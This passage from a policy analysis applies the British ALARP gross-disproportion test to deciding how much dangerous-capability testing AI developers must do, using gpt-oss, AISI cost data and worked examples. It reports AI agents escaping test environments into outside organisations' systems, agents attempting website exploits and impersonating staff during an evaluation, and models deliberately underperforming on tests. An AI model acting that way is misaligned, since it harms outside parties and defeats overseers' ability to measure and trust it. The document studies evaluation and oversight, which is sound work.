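Anthropic's record also shows that testers can miss easy improvements without bad intent. In the same review of its first year, the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That may be right, but confirming it would require running the evaluations with those techniques.

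Judgement can also lead to more caution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It concluded this within days of seeing the test results, without waiting for proof that the model had those abilities. But the tests had already found significant advances, and the decision is harder when tests find nothing and the release date is near.

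### Whether cost counts

None of the Code's rules on elicitation requires the developer to compare the cost of a test with its benefit. A recital on proportionality says that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the amount of documentation, should match the risk, but it doesn't mention cost. The Code requires "adequate" budgets for testers without specifying what the budgets must be adequate for.

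Following the recital could repeat the mistake in the Nimrod safety case, where a low estimate of the risk was used to justify not checking that estimate. The Code limits this danger by requiring every developer it covers to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unless a model qualifies for the lighter route, its developer must test for these risks with state-of-the-art elicitation, even if it expects to find nothing.

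Cost does come in indirectly, because the "state of the art" consists of methods that somebody has thought worth paying for, and attackers have budgets too. The Code's chairs wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. For companies like these, a month of expert testing is a small expense and the possible harm is large, so it hardly matters that the Code leaves out cost. The chairs worried that this might change. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models met when the Act passed. As computing gets cheaper, the same rules could apply to many ordinary models for which the full process would be excessive.

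The Code gives small companies some relief, such as letting them send less detailed reports. British law, by contrast, considers the cost of a precaution but not the company's size. The British approach seems fairer to the victims of a dangerous model, who are harmed just as much if a small company built it.

Anthropic's current policy mentions costs and benefits, but not for testing. Under it, Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost. Neither commitment covers whether to run another test or stop, so proposals to apply ALARP to AI would have to fill that gap.

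### The first investigations

The Commission's first cases under these rules may concern how companies contain their tests rather than how thorough the tests are. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

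On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. The decision may slip into January, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the investigations go ahead, the questions about outside evaluation could lead to the first official view of how much testing is enough, but containment is likely to get more attention.

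Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, but this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to collect data. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well, even though an agent that reaches another organisation's computers has affected the real world. The companies could therefore argue that the escape was laboratory testing that went wrong. That argument would fail for any model that was already on the market at the time. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend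 the Act.

Even a broad reading of the exclusion would not let a developer skip its tests. Once it releases a model in Europe, Article 55 applies, and the AI Office can ask whether the evaluation was good enough. Under that reading, the AI Act would oddly require a developer to test a model thoroughly before release but not to keep those tests from harming outsiders, though other laws, such as those against hacking, might still apply. Such harm also counts among the downsides of testing. Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act has no general exemption for research, but it protects only health and safety. It might therefore apply to an agent that disrupted a hospital, but probably not to one that broke into a software company.

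## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: the disproportion factor applied to elicitation

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, so it first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. It then published its methods, its results and some of the outside suggestions it had rejected. These details are enough to consider how a regulator using the gross disproportion test might have judged OpenAI's decision to stop testing.

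### Making the model as capable as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of extra training for gpt-oss. The first taught the model to comply with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. The second aimed to improve its abilities in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left this ability out of the study because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

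The team had in mind an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who cannot build such a model from scratch. At an assumed $2 an hour for an advanced chip, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI used to train the larger model.

The team compared the result with three open Chinese models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

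The biology training raised scores a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it to correct that weakness. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than one of the Chinese models.

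The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The team then tried three other ways of improving the model's performance, none of which added more than four percentage points.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a second reason for releasing the model. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the specially trained version, so gpt-oss would give attackers little they didn't already have.

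The comparison with o3 is weaker than it looks, because o3's own rating was a negative result. If OpenAI's testers had missed some of o3's ability, a model that scored just below o3 might also be more dangerous than they thought. They had little room for error in biology, where o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests, according to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and one of OpenAI's outside reviewers.

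The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

OpenAI considered a recommendation only if it could carry it out within 14 business days. It declined a recommendation to use a stronger set-up across all the tests, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had partly tried this already and saw "limited expected additional gains" from full reruns. This is close to an ALARP argument, and the small gains from similar methods in cybersecurity support it, but it lacks figures for the cost and benefit of the reruns. Suppose they would have cost £200,000 and had a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing an ability that would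 otherwise cause £500 million of harm. Their expected benefit would have been £250,000, so OpenAI should have done them even without a disproportion factor.

METR also asked exactly which scores would classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far gpt-oss fell below them. That distance matters when deciding whether to stop testing, because another round is worth far more if a small improvement would change the classification.

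### A campaign with a price list

OpenAI did not say what its tests cost, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of its costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes hacking tests in which each model could use up to 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's partner, the security company Irregular, paid from under $1 to nearly $100 for each attempt at its own tasks.

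Success rates rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. On two simulated network attacks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, having risen by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million.

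At $10 an attempt, a tester could try 100 tasks ten times each for $10,000. Extra computing doesn't help on every task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, every model levelled off within its usual budget on a set of healthcare questions. AISI thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit.

### When the next round is worth its price

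The gross disproportion test can be written as a rule for testing. A developer must run another round as long as

cost of the round ≤ disproportion factor × chance that the ability is present but unseen × chance that this round finds it × harm avoided by acting on the find.

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous ability that testing has not yet found. Each round of testing costs £1 million and has a 50% chance of finding the ability if it is there. Acting on that discovery would avoid £500 million of harm. The expected benefit of the first round is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 × £500 million = £5 million.

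If the first round finds nothing, the developer should think the ability less likely. Imagine 10,000 models like this one, of which 200 have the ability. The round exposes 100 of the 200. That leaves 9,900 models that passed, including 100 that have the ability, so the chance has fallen to 100 in 9,900, or 1.01%. After a second failure it is 50 in 9,850, or 0.51%. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. It roughly halves the value of each new round:

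| Round | Chance beforehand that the model has the ability | Expected benefit | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | £5.0m | Required | Required | Required |
| 2 | 1.01% | £2.5m | Required | Required | Required |
| 3 | 0.51% | £1.27m | Required | Required | Required |
| 4 | 0.25% | £0.64m | No | Required | Required |
| 5 | 0.13% | £0.32m | No | No | Required |
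| 6 | 0.06% | £0.16m | No | No | Required |
| 7 | 0.03% | £0.08m | No | No | No |

So the developer must run three rounds at a factor of 1, four at a factor of 3 and six at a factor of 10. British nuclear regulation used 10 as the starting point for high risks to the public. At a factor of 3, the fifth round is narrowly not required, because it costs £1 million and the test justifies spending only £0.96 million on it.

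Moving from a factor of 1 to a factor of 10 sounds drastic, but it adds only three rounds. The benefit halves each time, so three more rounds cut it by a factor of eight and a fourth would cut it by sixteen. A tenfold factor therefore buys between three and four more rounds. In general the number of rounds is about

1 + log₂(factor × benefit of the first round ÷ cost of a round),

rounded down.

The formula multiplies the factor by the harm, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. A developer that used no disproportion factor but estimated the harm at £5 billion would also have to run six rounds. If the developer and its regulator can't agree on how bad the harm would be, there is little point in arguing separately about whether the factor should be 5 or 10.

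In this example, the bias towards safety adds three extra rounds, which cost £3 million and avoid about £1.1 million of expected harm. The six rounds together still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because they cost at most £6 million and avoid £9.8 million of expected harm. But a regulator shouldn't judge them only as a package, because a package of nine rounds would also pass, even though the ninth would avoid only about £20,000 of expected harm.

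Raising the factor adds more rounds when each round is less likely to find the ability. If a round had only a 20% chance of finding it, the benefit of running another would fall by about a fifth each time, and the developer would have to run four rounds at a factor of 1 and fourteen at a factor of 10.

### Rounds that share a blind spot

The example assumes that each round has an independent 50% chance of finding the ability. But the 50% could also mean that half of all hidden abilities are ones this method always finds, and the rest are ones it never finds. In that case, the first round is still worth £5 million, but the second is worth nothing because the method has already found everything it can.

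After six failed rounds, a developer that used the table would put the chance of a hidden ability at about 1 in 3,100, when the true chance would be 1 in 99. It would also have spent £5 million repeating the first method, while a different method with a 50% chance of finding what the first one misses would be worth £2.5 million.

Real tests lie between these extremes. When Wallace and colleagues estimated how often gpt-oss would solve a hacking puzzle if it could keep retrying, they allowed for a model's tendency to fail the same way twice by raising the number of attempts to a power. If the power were 0.7, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only about 25 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them, a long extrapolation from the 16 attempts per puzzle that OpenAI ran.

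A regulator should ask how the next round of testing would differ from the last, because six rounds of the same method justify less confidence than six rounds of different methods. HSE already expects dutyholders to consider different options and combinations of them, so this would be a small change to the British approach.

Later rounds can also be worth more than earlier ones. No model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who tried 5, 10 and then 20 million tokens would have seen three failures and might have stopped one round too early. Recording how far the model got each time, and not only whether it finished, would help the tester notice that it was still making progress. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough to show that more computing no longer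 lets a model reach harder tasks. Such a budget would be a better minimum requirement than a fixed number of attempts.

AISI's results also suggest a different pattern of costs. If each doubling of the budget adds about the same chance of success, each round costs twice as much as the last but brings about the same benefit. Suppose each round is worth £400,000 and the first costs £50,000. At a factor of 1 the developer must run four rounds, and at a factor of 10 it must run seven. The higher factor again adds three rounds, but it raises the total bill from £750,000 to £6.35 million, whereas the developer in the first example only had to double its spending.

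### A model that hides what it can do

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model could recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately perform poorly.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the dangerous ability would hide it in every round. Then ordinary rounds cannot remove 0.2 percentage points of the original 2% risk. At £500 million, that leaves £1 million of expected harm, however many ordinary rounds the developer runs. The developer would do better to spend its next £1 million on finding out whether the model is hiding something.

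OpenAI's method partly guards against a model failing tests on purpose, because training a model to succeed at a task makes it harder for the model to keep failing deliberately. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers need examples of success to train on. The training would therefore not reveal a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Deliberate deception was probably a minor worry for gpt-oss, which struggled with time limits and often gave up too soon. It is a more serious worry for the much stronger models of late 2026.

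### A find that changes little

The last term in the formula is the harm avoided by acting on what testing finds, not all the harm the model could do. OpenAI's comparison with other open models is relevant to this term. If attackers could get 90% of the same help from a Chinese model, withholding gpt-oss would avoid only 10% of the harm. That reduces the £500 million in the example to £50 million, and the duty then requires no rounds at a factor of 1, one round at a factor of 3 and three at a factor of 10.

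The reasoning is sound for one developer. OpenAI's comparison was also cautious in one respect, because the team gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to its open rivals, and so probably underestimated how much attackers could already get from those rivals. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last and correctly say that it adds little. After ten such releases, attackers may have a very dangerous model even though no developer was ever required to test much.

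Wallace and colleagues recognised this and said that developers should also consider the absolute risk. A regulator could include absolute risk in the formula by valuing the harm as though other developers would also hold back models with the same ability. This would be unfair to a company whose foreign competitors face no such rule, and would overstate what the company's own restraint achieves. But it would stop companies from citing each other as a reason not to test.

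### Harm that nobody can estimate

A developer might put the harm from a missed ability at £50 million or at £5 billion and have little evidence either way. In most ALARP decisions an error that large would settle the answer. Here its effect is smaller, because each extra round halves what remains:

| Harm avoided | Rounds required at factor 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 3 | £3 million |
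| £500 million | 6 | £6 million |
| £5 billion | 9 | £9 million |

A hundredfold disagreement about the harm only triples the testing bill. If the developer thinks all three figures are equally likely, it should use their average, about £1.85 billion, and run eight rounds. (An average is no help if the harm has no upper limit, which is one of the objections to using ALARP for AI at all.)

The same is true of the 2%. A developer that guesses 0.2% instead cuts what it must spend on any single round to a tenth, but avoids only three of the six rounds. So the formula is harder to manipulate than it first appears, as long as the rounds are independent. It doesn't protect against a developer that exaggerates how good its tests are. If the developer claims that each round has a 90% chance of finding the ability when the real figure is 20%, it will stop after one round at a factor of 1, or two at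 a factor of 10, and be far too confident.

### What a negative result supports

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could retry.

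A test's failure to find an ability is evidence that the ability is absent, though they are right that no test can prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if it was there, which is the 50% in the example. The team that reported 5% would have needed to say how often its tools had missed abilities before, and nobody had a good answer.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list assumptions like this one and defend them to outside experts. A developer could support its 50% figure by training several models to have a harmless ability that they show only in unusual conditions, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking its testers to pick them out. If the testers find the ability in five out of ten models trained to have it, 50% is a reasonable first guess, though a planted ability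 may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

A negative result can also put a lower bound on an attacker's costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a model may have an ability but show it only occasionally, so the obstacle for an attacker is the cost of making enough attempts. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts at $10 each and all of them fail. The tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%, which means an attacker using the same methods would have to spend at least about $3,300 per success on average. That finding is definite but not very comforting, because an attacker with $1 million could afford to spend that amount about 300 times.

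To show with the same confidence that a success would cost more than $1 million, the tester would have to spend about $3 million, three times that attacker's budget, without a single success.

AISI and Irregular use the same measure, cost per success, to choose how long each attempt should run. The cheapest length is intermediate, because attempts that are too short rarely succeed, and when they are too long the tester keeps paying for hours after some have gone wrong. This helps testers plan a round efficiently, but they can't use it to decide when to stop, because cost per success can't be calculated when no attempt has succeeded.

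The conclusions the result supports also depend on who might misuse the model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions that don't refuse requests and the ability to train the model further. Once the weights are public, attackers have almost the same advantages and no time limit. Wallace and colleagues listed several things that could have raised gpt-oss's scores, including larger training sets and better tools. Their tests are good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in the autumn of 2025, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with the same weights today.

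### Staff, delay and runaway agents

Computing costs are the easiest to count, but they may matter least for the largest companies. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or over $100 million a day. Under British law, a company's ability to pay doesn't affect its duty, so Anthropic would not have to do more testing than a small competitor. But at that level of spending, the cost of computing is unlikely to be what limits testing.

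Experts are scarcer. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up 52 laboratory procedures from their own work, with three questions about each. Another 12 experts answered a sample of the questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. For another test, it used 19 experts. The team listed the need for expert-written material among the limits on its training data.

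Delay can be a greater burden than both. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the gpt-oss launch in July 2025, a few days before it was due, saying the team needed more time for safety tests. The models came out about three weeks later.

An AI developer would have a strong reason to start testing early if it could count only the extra delay, as a power station does when it fits a part during a planned shutdown. Suppose a round of testing costs £50,000 and delays the release by two weeks, at £1 million a week. With the other figures from the main example and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must run five rounds. If it can test while its engineers are still finishing the product, testing causes no delay and it must run ten.

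Testing can also hurt people. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an incident report about AI agents that had attempted exploits on its website and impersonated staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation, though they didn't get any private data. An ALARP assessment should subtract this kind of risk from the benefit of the test, as offshore operators do when fitting a valve would endanger a diver. If each round of hacking tests had a 1% chance of letting an agent escape and do £5 million of damage, the developer would subtract £50,000 from the benefit of each round. That is little compared with the first round's benefit of £5 million, but about a third of the sixth round's. If the chance of escape were 2%, the developer would no longer have to run the sixth round, even with a disproportion factor of 10. Better containment would then be a cheaper way to satisfy the rule than giving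 up the test.

### Cheaper computing, longer duties

Since cost is on one side of the formula, a fall in the price of testing makes more of it reasonably practicable even if nothing else changes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If testing got cheaper at that rate, the £1 million round would cost £77,000 after a year. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer in the example would then have to run ten rounds instead of six, but its total bill would fall from £6 million to £770,000.

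That is too optimistic for most testing. Much of the 13-fold fall comes from people switching to newer, cheaper models that do the same job. A tester can't switch, because the aim is to test a particular model. According to The Decoder, AISI paid about $85 for one 100-million-token hacking test with an Anthropic model and $1.19 for the same test with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the cheaper test doesn't measure what Anthropic's model can do. The size of the fall also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

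The price of raw computing is a better guide to what it costs to test a particular model. Roodman and Bye say that AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than compute. If they are comparing rates of decline on a logarithmic scale, which is the reading that also makes sense of their figure for electricity, computing gets about a third cheaper each year. Staff don't get cheaper at all. The table shows how many rounds the main example would require after one year under different assumptions:

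| What happens to the price | Cost of a round | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £1 million | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| The whole cost falls with raw computing | £650,000 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Half is staff, and the rest falls 13-fold | £540,000 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| The whole cost falls 13-fold | £77,000 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

In the more realistic middle rows, the duty grows by about one round a year. It could grow faster if AI takes over some of the experts' work, such as writing test questions or grading answers, because the tester can use whichever model is cheapest for that work.

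Even as tokens get cheaper, each attempt at a task gets more expensive as models become able to attempt longer tasks. AISI found that the computing a model needs rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a person, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. At $85 for 100 million tokens, an attempt that used a billion would cost $850, which is still small compared with the harm that a week of skilled hacking could do.

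Computing gets cheaper for attackers as well. If its price falls by a third each year, $1 million will buy in two years what costs about $2.3 million today. A developer that keeps control of its model can test again as prices fall and add safeguards if it finds a dangerous capability. OpenAI can also test gpt-oss again, but finding one would help much less because it can't take the model back. An open-weight developer that wants to match its attackers therefore has to test before release with as much computing as they will be able to buy later.

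## Proposals to apply ALARP to frontier AI and the objections to them

The main AI rules don't use the gross disproportion test, but a few researchers have suggested applying ALARP to AI. Most of them would use it to decide how far a company should reduce a risk. Of four published proposals, only one explains how to decide when to stop testing a model, and it leaves out ALARP's bias towards safety.

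### The trouble with "as far as possible"

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that nobody could comply, because a developer can always add one more precaution.

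Their evidence came from medical devices, where European law already used the phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The revised version required manufacturers to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. One trade publication advised companies to put any thoughts about cost in a separate document.

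This is a good argument for a rule that explicitly includes cost. Companies will consider cost under any law, and an inspector can challenge a company's calculation only if the company has handed it over.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the drafts. They liked its bias towards precaution. They also liked that the permitted disproportion grows with the risk, which they thought suited AI's "fat tail" of unlikely but very severe harms. This second reason is weaker than it looks because, on the usual nuclear scale, the disproportion factor depends on how likely people are to die, so an unlikely catastrophe could get a small factor.

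The final Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's amendments. Article 55 sets separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and it doesn't mention ALARP either.

### A middle band and a risk owner

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses ALARP as part of a scheme with two risk limits. A company whose risk was above the upper limit could not go ahead, whatever the safeguards cost. Between the limits, ALARP would apply.

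Koessler and colleagues also suggest that crossing a risk limit could oblige the company to run extra tests, perhaps with outsiders. But the company needs a risk estimate to know that it has crossed the limit, and that estimate depends heavily on earlier tests, so a company that tested lightly might never trigger the extra ones. The researchers consider risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases. For now, they would use risk limits to help set limits on what a model can do, and rely mainly on those capability limits.

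Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, bring ALARP into safety cases for frontier models. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to argue that a model is safe because nobody found a problem just before release. Aircraft makers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to the engineering decisions they made throughout its development, not only to test flights that didn't crash.

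An AI developer could do something similar for weapons knowledge. It might record that it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests because it could not remove all the relevant material from the training data, and that it added another safeguard because refusals sometimes fail. A "risk owner" would then use ALARP to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. With several safeguards, less would depend on a single negative test. But Feakins and colleagues give no rule for how much testing each step needs.

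### Putting a price on more checking

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), a team that included HSE staff, address testing effort. Their example is an engineering company deciding how much to pay for further checks on the reliability of a program that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds.

A human inspector costs £350 per image and is assumed, for simplicity, never to make a mistake. The program costs almost nothing to run, but in a test on 246 images it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. It caught all 60 welds with "lack of penetration", where the metal had not filled the joint. Missing one of those could lead to a failure costing nearly £100,000 on average.

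The method is called value of information. The analyst works out the expected cost of each way of inspecting the welds, given what is known now, and picks the cheapest. The analyst then assumes that further checks reveal the program's exact error rates, and picks the cheapest option for each possible result. The average saving over the first choice is the most that the checks can be worth.

Further checks on 100 images of welds with lack of penetration were worth £5,107. If the checks cost more than that, Di Francesco and colleagues would stop and treat the risk from the program as ALARP. Further checks on sound welds were worth nothing. The program made errors on those too, but knowing more about its errors was not expected to change how the company should inspect the welds.

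The usual British test requires spending beyond break-even, and a disproportion factor of 3 would apparently raise the limit to £15,321. But a factor would be out of place in this example, because human inspection was already the best choice for faulty welds. More checks could only show that the company might save money by using the program, and there is no reason for the law to make a company spend more on checks than it expects them to save.

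An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its model has an ability that would cause £400 million of harm, and safeguards that would prevent all of that harm cost £10 million. The expected harm is £8 million. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £80 million to prevent it, so it has to add the safeguards before any test. A test could then save it only the £10 million, by showing that the model lacks the ability.

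Now suppose the only effective response is to withhold the model, at a cost of £300 million. The developer wouldn't have to do that on a 2% suspicion that the model has the ability, but would if a test found it. A perfect test would prevent £8 million of expected harm, and the developer would have to pay up to £74 million for it, after allowing for the 2% chance of having to withhold the model. So a duty to test matters most when the response is too expensive to require on suspicion alone.

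### What a testing duty might contain

Nobody has proposed a complete testing duty along these lines. The one below is a construction from British safety law and the four proposals.

| Element | Rule | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dutyholder | The company that releases the model, and anyone who later retrains it for a new use | The 1974 Act |
| Hazard list | Dangerous abilities the model might credibly have, listed during development and kept up to date | Offshore safety cases, hazard logs |
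| Upper limit | Above a level of risk set by government, no release, whatever further tests or safeguards would cost | Tolerability bands |
| Minimum good practice | Published tests that every developer must run or match, without arguing about cost | Relevant good practice |
| Factor | Beyond the minimum, run the next test unless its cost exceeds its benefit by more than a set multiple | Gross disproportion |
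| Burden of proof | The developer must justify each test it refuses | Section 40 of the 1974 Act |
| Written record | The tests considered, their costs and likely benefits, and what the developer will do if they find something | Risk assessment law, value of information |
| Challenge | The regulator sees the record before release, and can order tests or refuse permission | Offshore safety cases |

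The hazard list needs to be written carefully. Feakins and colleagues mention an influential definition of catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A developer that applied this definition literally could leave an ability likely to kill 500 people off the list. It would be simpler for the regulator to name the abilities, much as the EU's Code names four kinds of risk.

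The factor should probably depend on the worst credible outcome and not on the estimated risk, to avoid repeating the Nimrod's problem.

The burden of proof matters when the developer and the regulator disagree. Suppose a developer refuses to run a £2 million test because it sees only a 0.1% chance of finding an ability that would cause £100 million of harm. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, it would have to spend at most £1 million, so the refusal looks justified. If the regulator thinks the chance is 1%, the limit is £10 million and the developer would have to run the test. The burden of proof is on the developer, so it must run the test if it can't defend its 0.1% estimate.

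### Too strict and too lax

Koopman and Widen (2024) suggest briefly, in an appendix to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, that ALARP may be both "too rigorous and too lax" for new technology. Their point applies well to AI.

ALARP can be too strict, because a company must keep reducing a risk that people would already accept, if doing more is practicable. It can also be too lax, because a company meets the duty by doing everything practicable, even if that leaves a new technology unacceptably dangerous.

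Both problems could arise in testing. Another hundred attempts at a hacking task may cost only £1,000, so a developer might feel unable to refuse them even if they would reveal little. There may also be no known way to expose some ability. The developer then has no test to run and meets the duty without learning anything, much as the mine owner in *Marshall* was excused for a fault that nobody could have detected.

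ALARP's upper limit on tolerable risk addresses the objection that the rule is too lax. The regulator could still refuse a release if the remaining risk was unacceptable, even if the developer had run every practicable test. But it is difficult to tell whether the risk is unacceptable if no test for it exists. The regulator would then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the model can do in related fields, or require safeguards anyway.

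The objection that ALARP is too strict is easier to answer in theory than in practice. If a £1,000 test has an expected benefit of £50, the developer can refuse it even if the rule requires tests that cost up to 10 times their benefit. But justifying the refusal in writing might cost more than the test, so developers might run it anyway, and requirements could ratchet up as they did in the nuclear industry. A regulator could avoid some of this by letting developers skip very low-value tests without a written case.

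The lack of settled good practice is harder to fix. Under British law, companies in a new field must work from first principles, but competent AI testers may disagree about what those principles require. Feakins and colleagues count the missing standards among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. The regulator's first list of minimum tests would therefore be partly guesswork, and the regulator would need to set a deadline for revising it.

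Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which reducing risk is usually only one. A driverless taxi that stops when it can't handle a situation may protect its passengers but block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving driverless taxis. A duty to test AI needs at least one constraint besides reducing risk, because a developer shouldn't be able to excuse an AI agent's escape from a test into a hospital's computers by pointing out that the test was informative.

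### Odds that nobody can estimate

The formula for testing requires several probabilities that nobody can measure well. Koessler and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of past incidents and poor understanding of why AI systems fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about likely attackers and society's weak points.

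One reply is to split the estimate between the government and the developer. The government could publish standard figures for the harm from each kind of attack and the chance that someone would try it, much as it publishes a value for preventing a fatality. The developer would estimate only whether its model has the dangerous capability and whether a test would find it. The standard figures would be rough, but a developer could no longer reduce its duty by assuming a less severe disaster.

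Koessler and colleagues also suggest guarding against convenient estimates by asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack. For a biological weapon, the stages might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. This makes it harder for one person to steer the answer, but it can magnify a shared bias. If five assessors each put their stage at half its true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value. The stages are also related, since a model that can help with one can probably help with others. A regulator should therefore ask for an estimate of the whole attack as a check.

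As the gpt-oss example showed, bad estimates matter less for a testing rule than for most ALARP decisions, provided that each round of testing is a fresh chance to find the dangerous capability.

### When the harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this difficulty because it allows a risk owner to deploy a system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

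The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the benefit is infinite, the ratio of cost to benefit is zero for any finite cost, so the company can never refuse a measure as grossly disproportionate. ALARP would require it to keep testing for as long as testing reduced the risk at all.

An analyst could use a finite figure instead. At £2 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to £16,000 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. The table shows the most a developer would have to spend on a measure that reduced the chance of this happening:

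| Reduction in the chance | Factor 1 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
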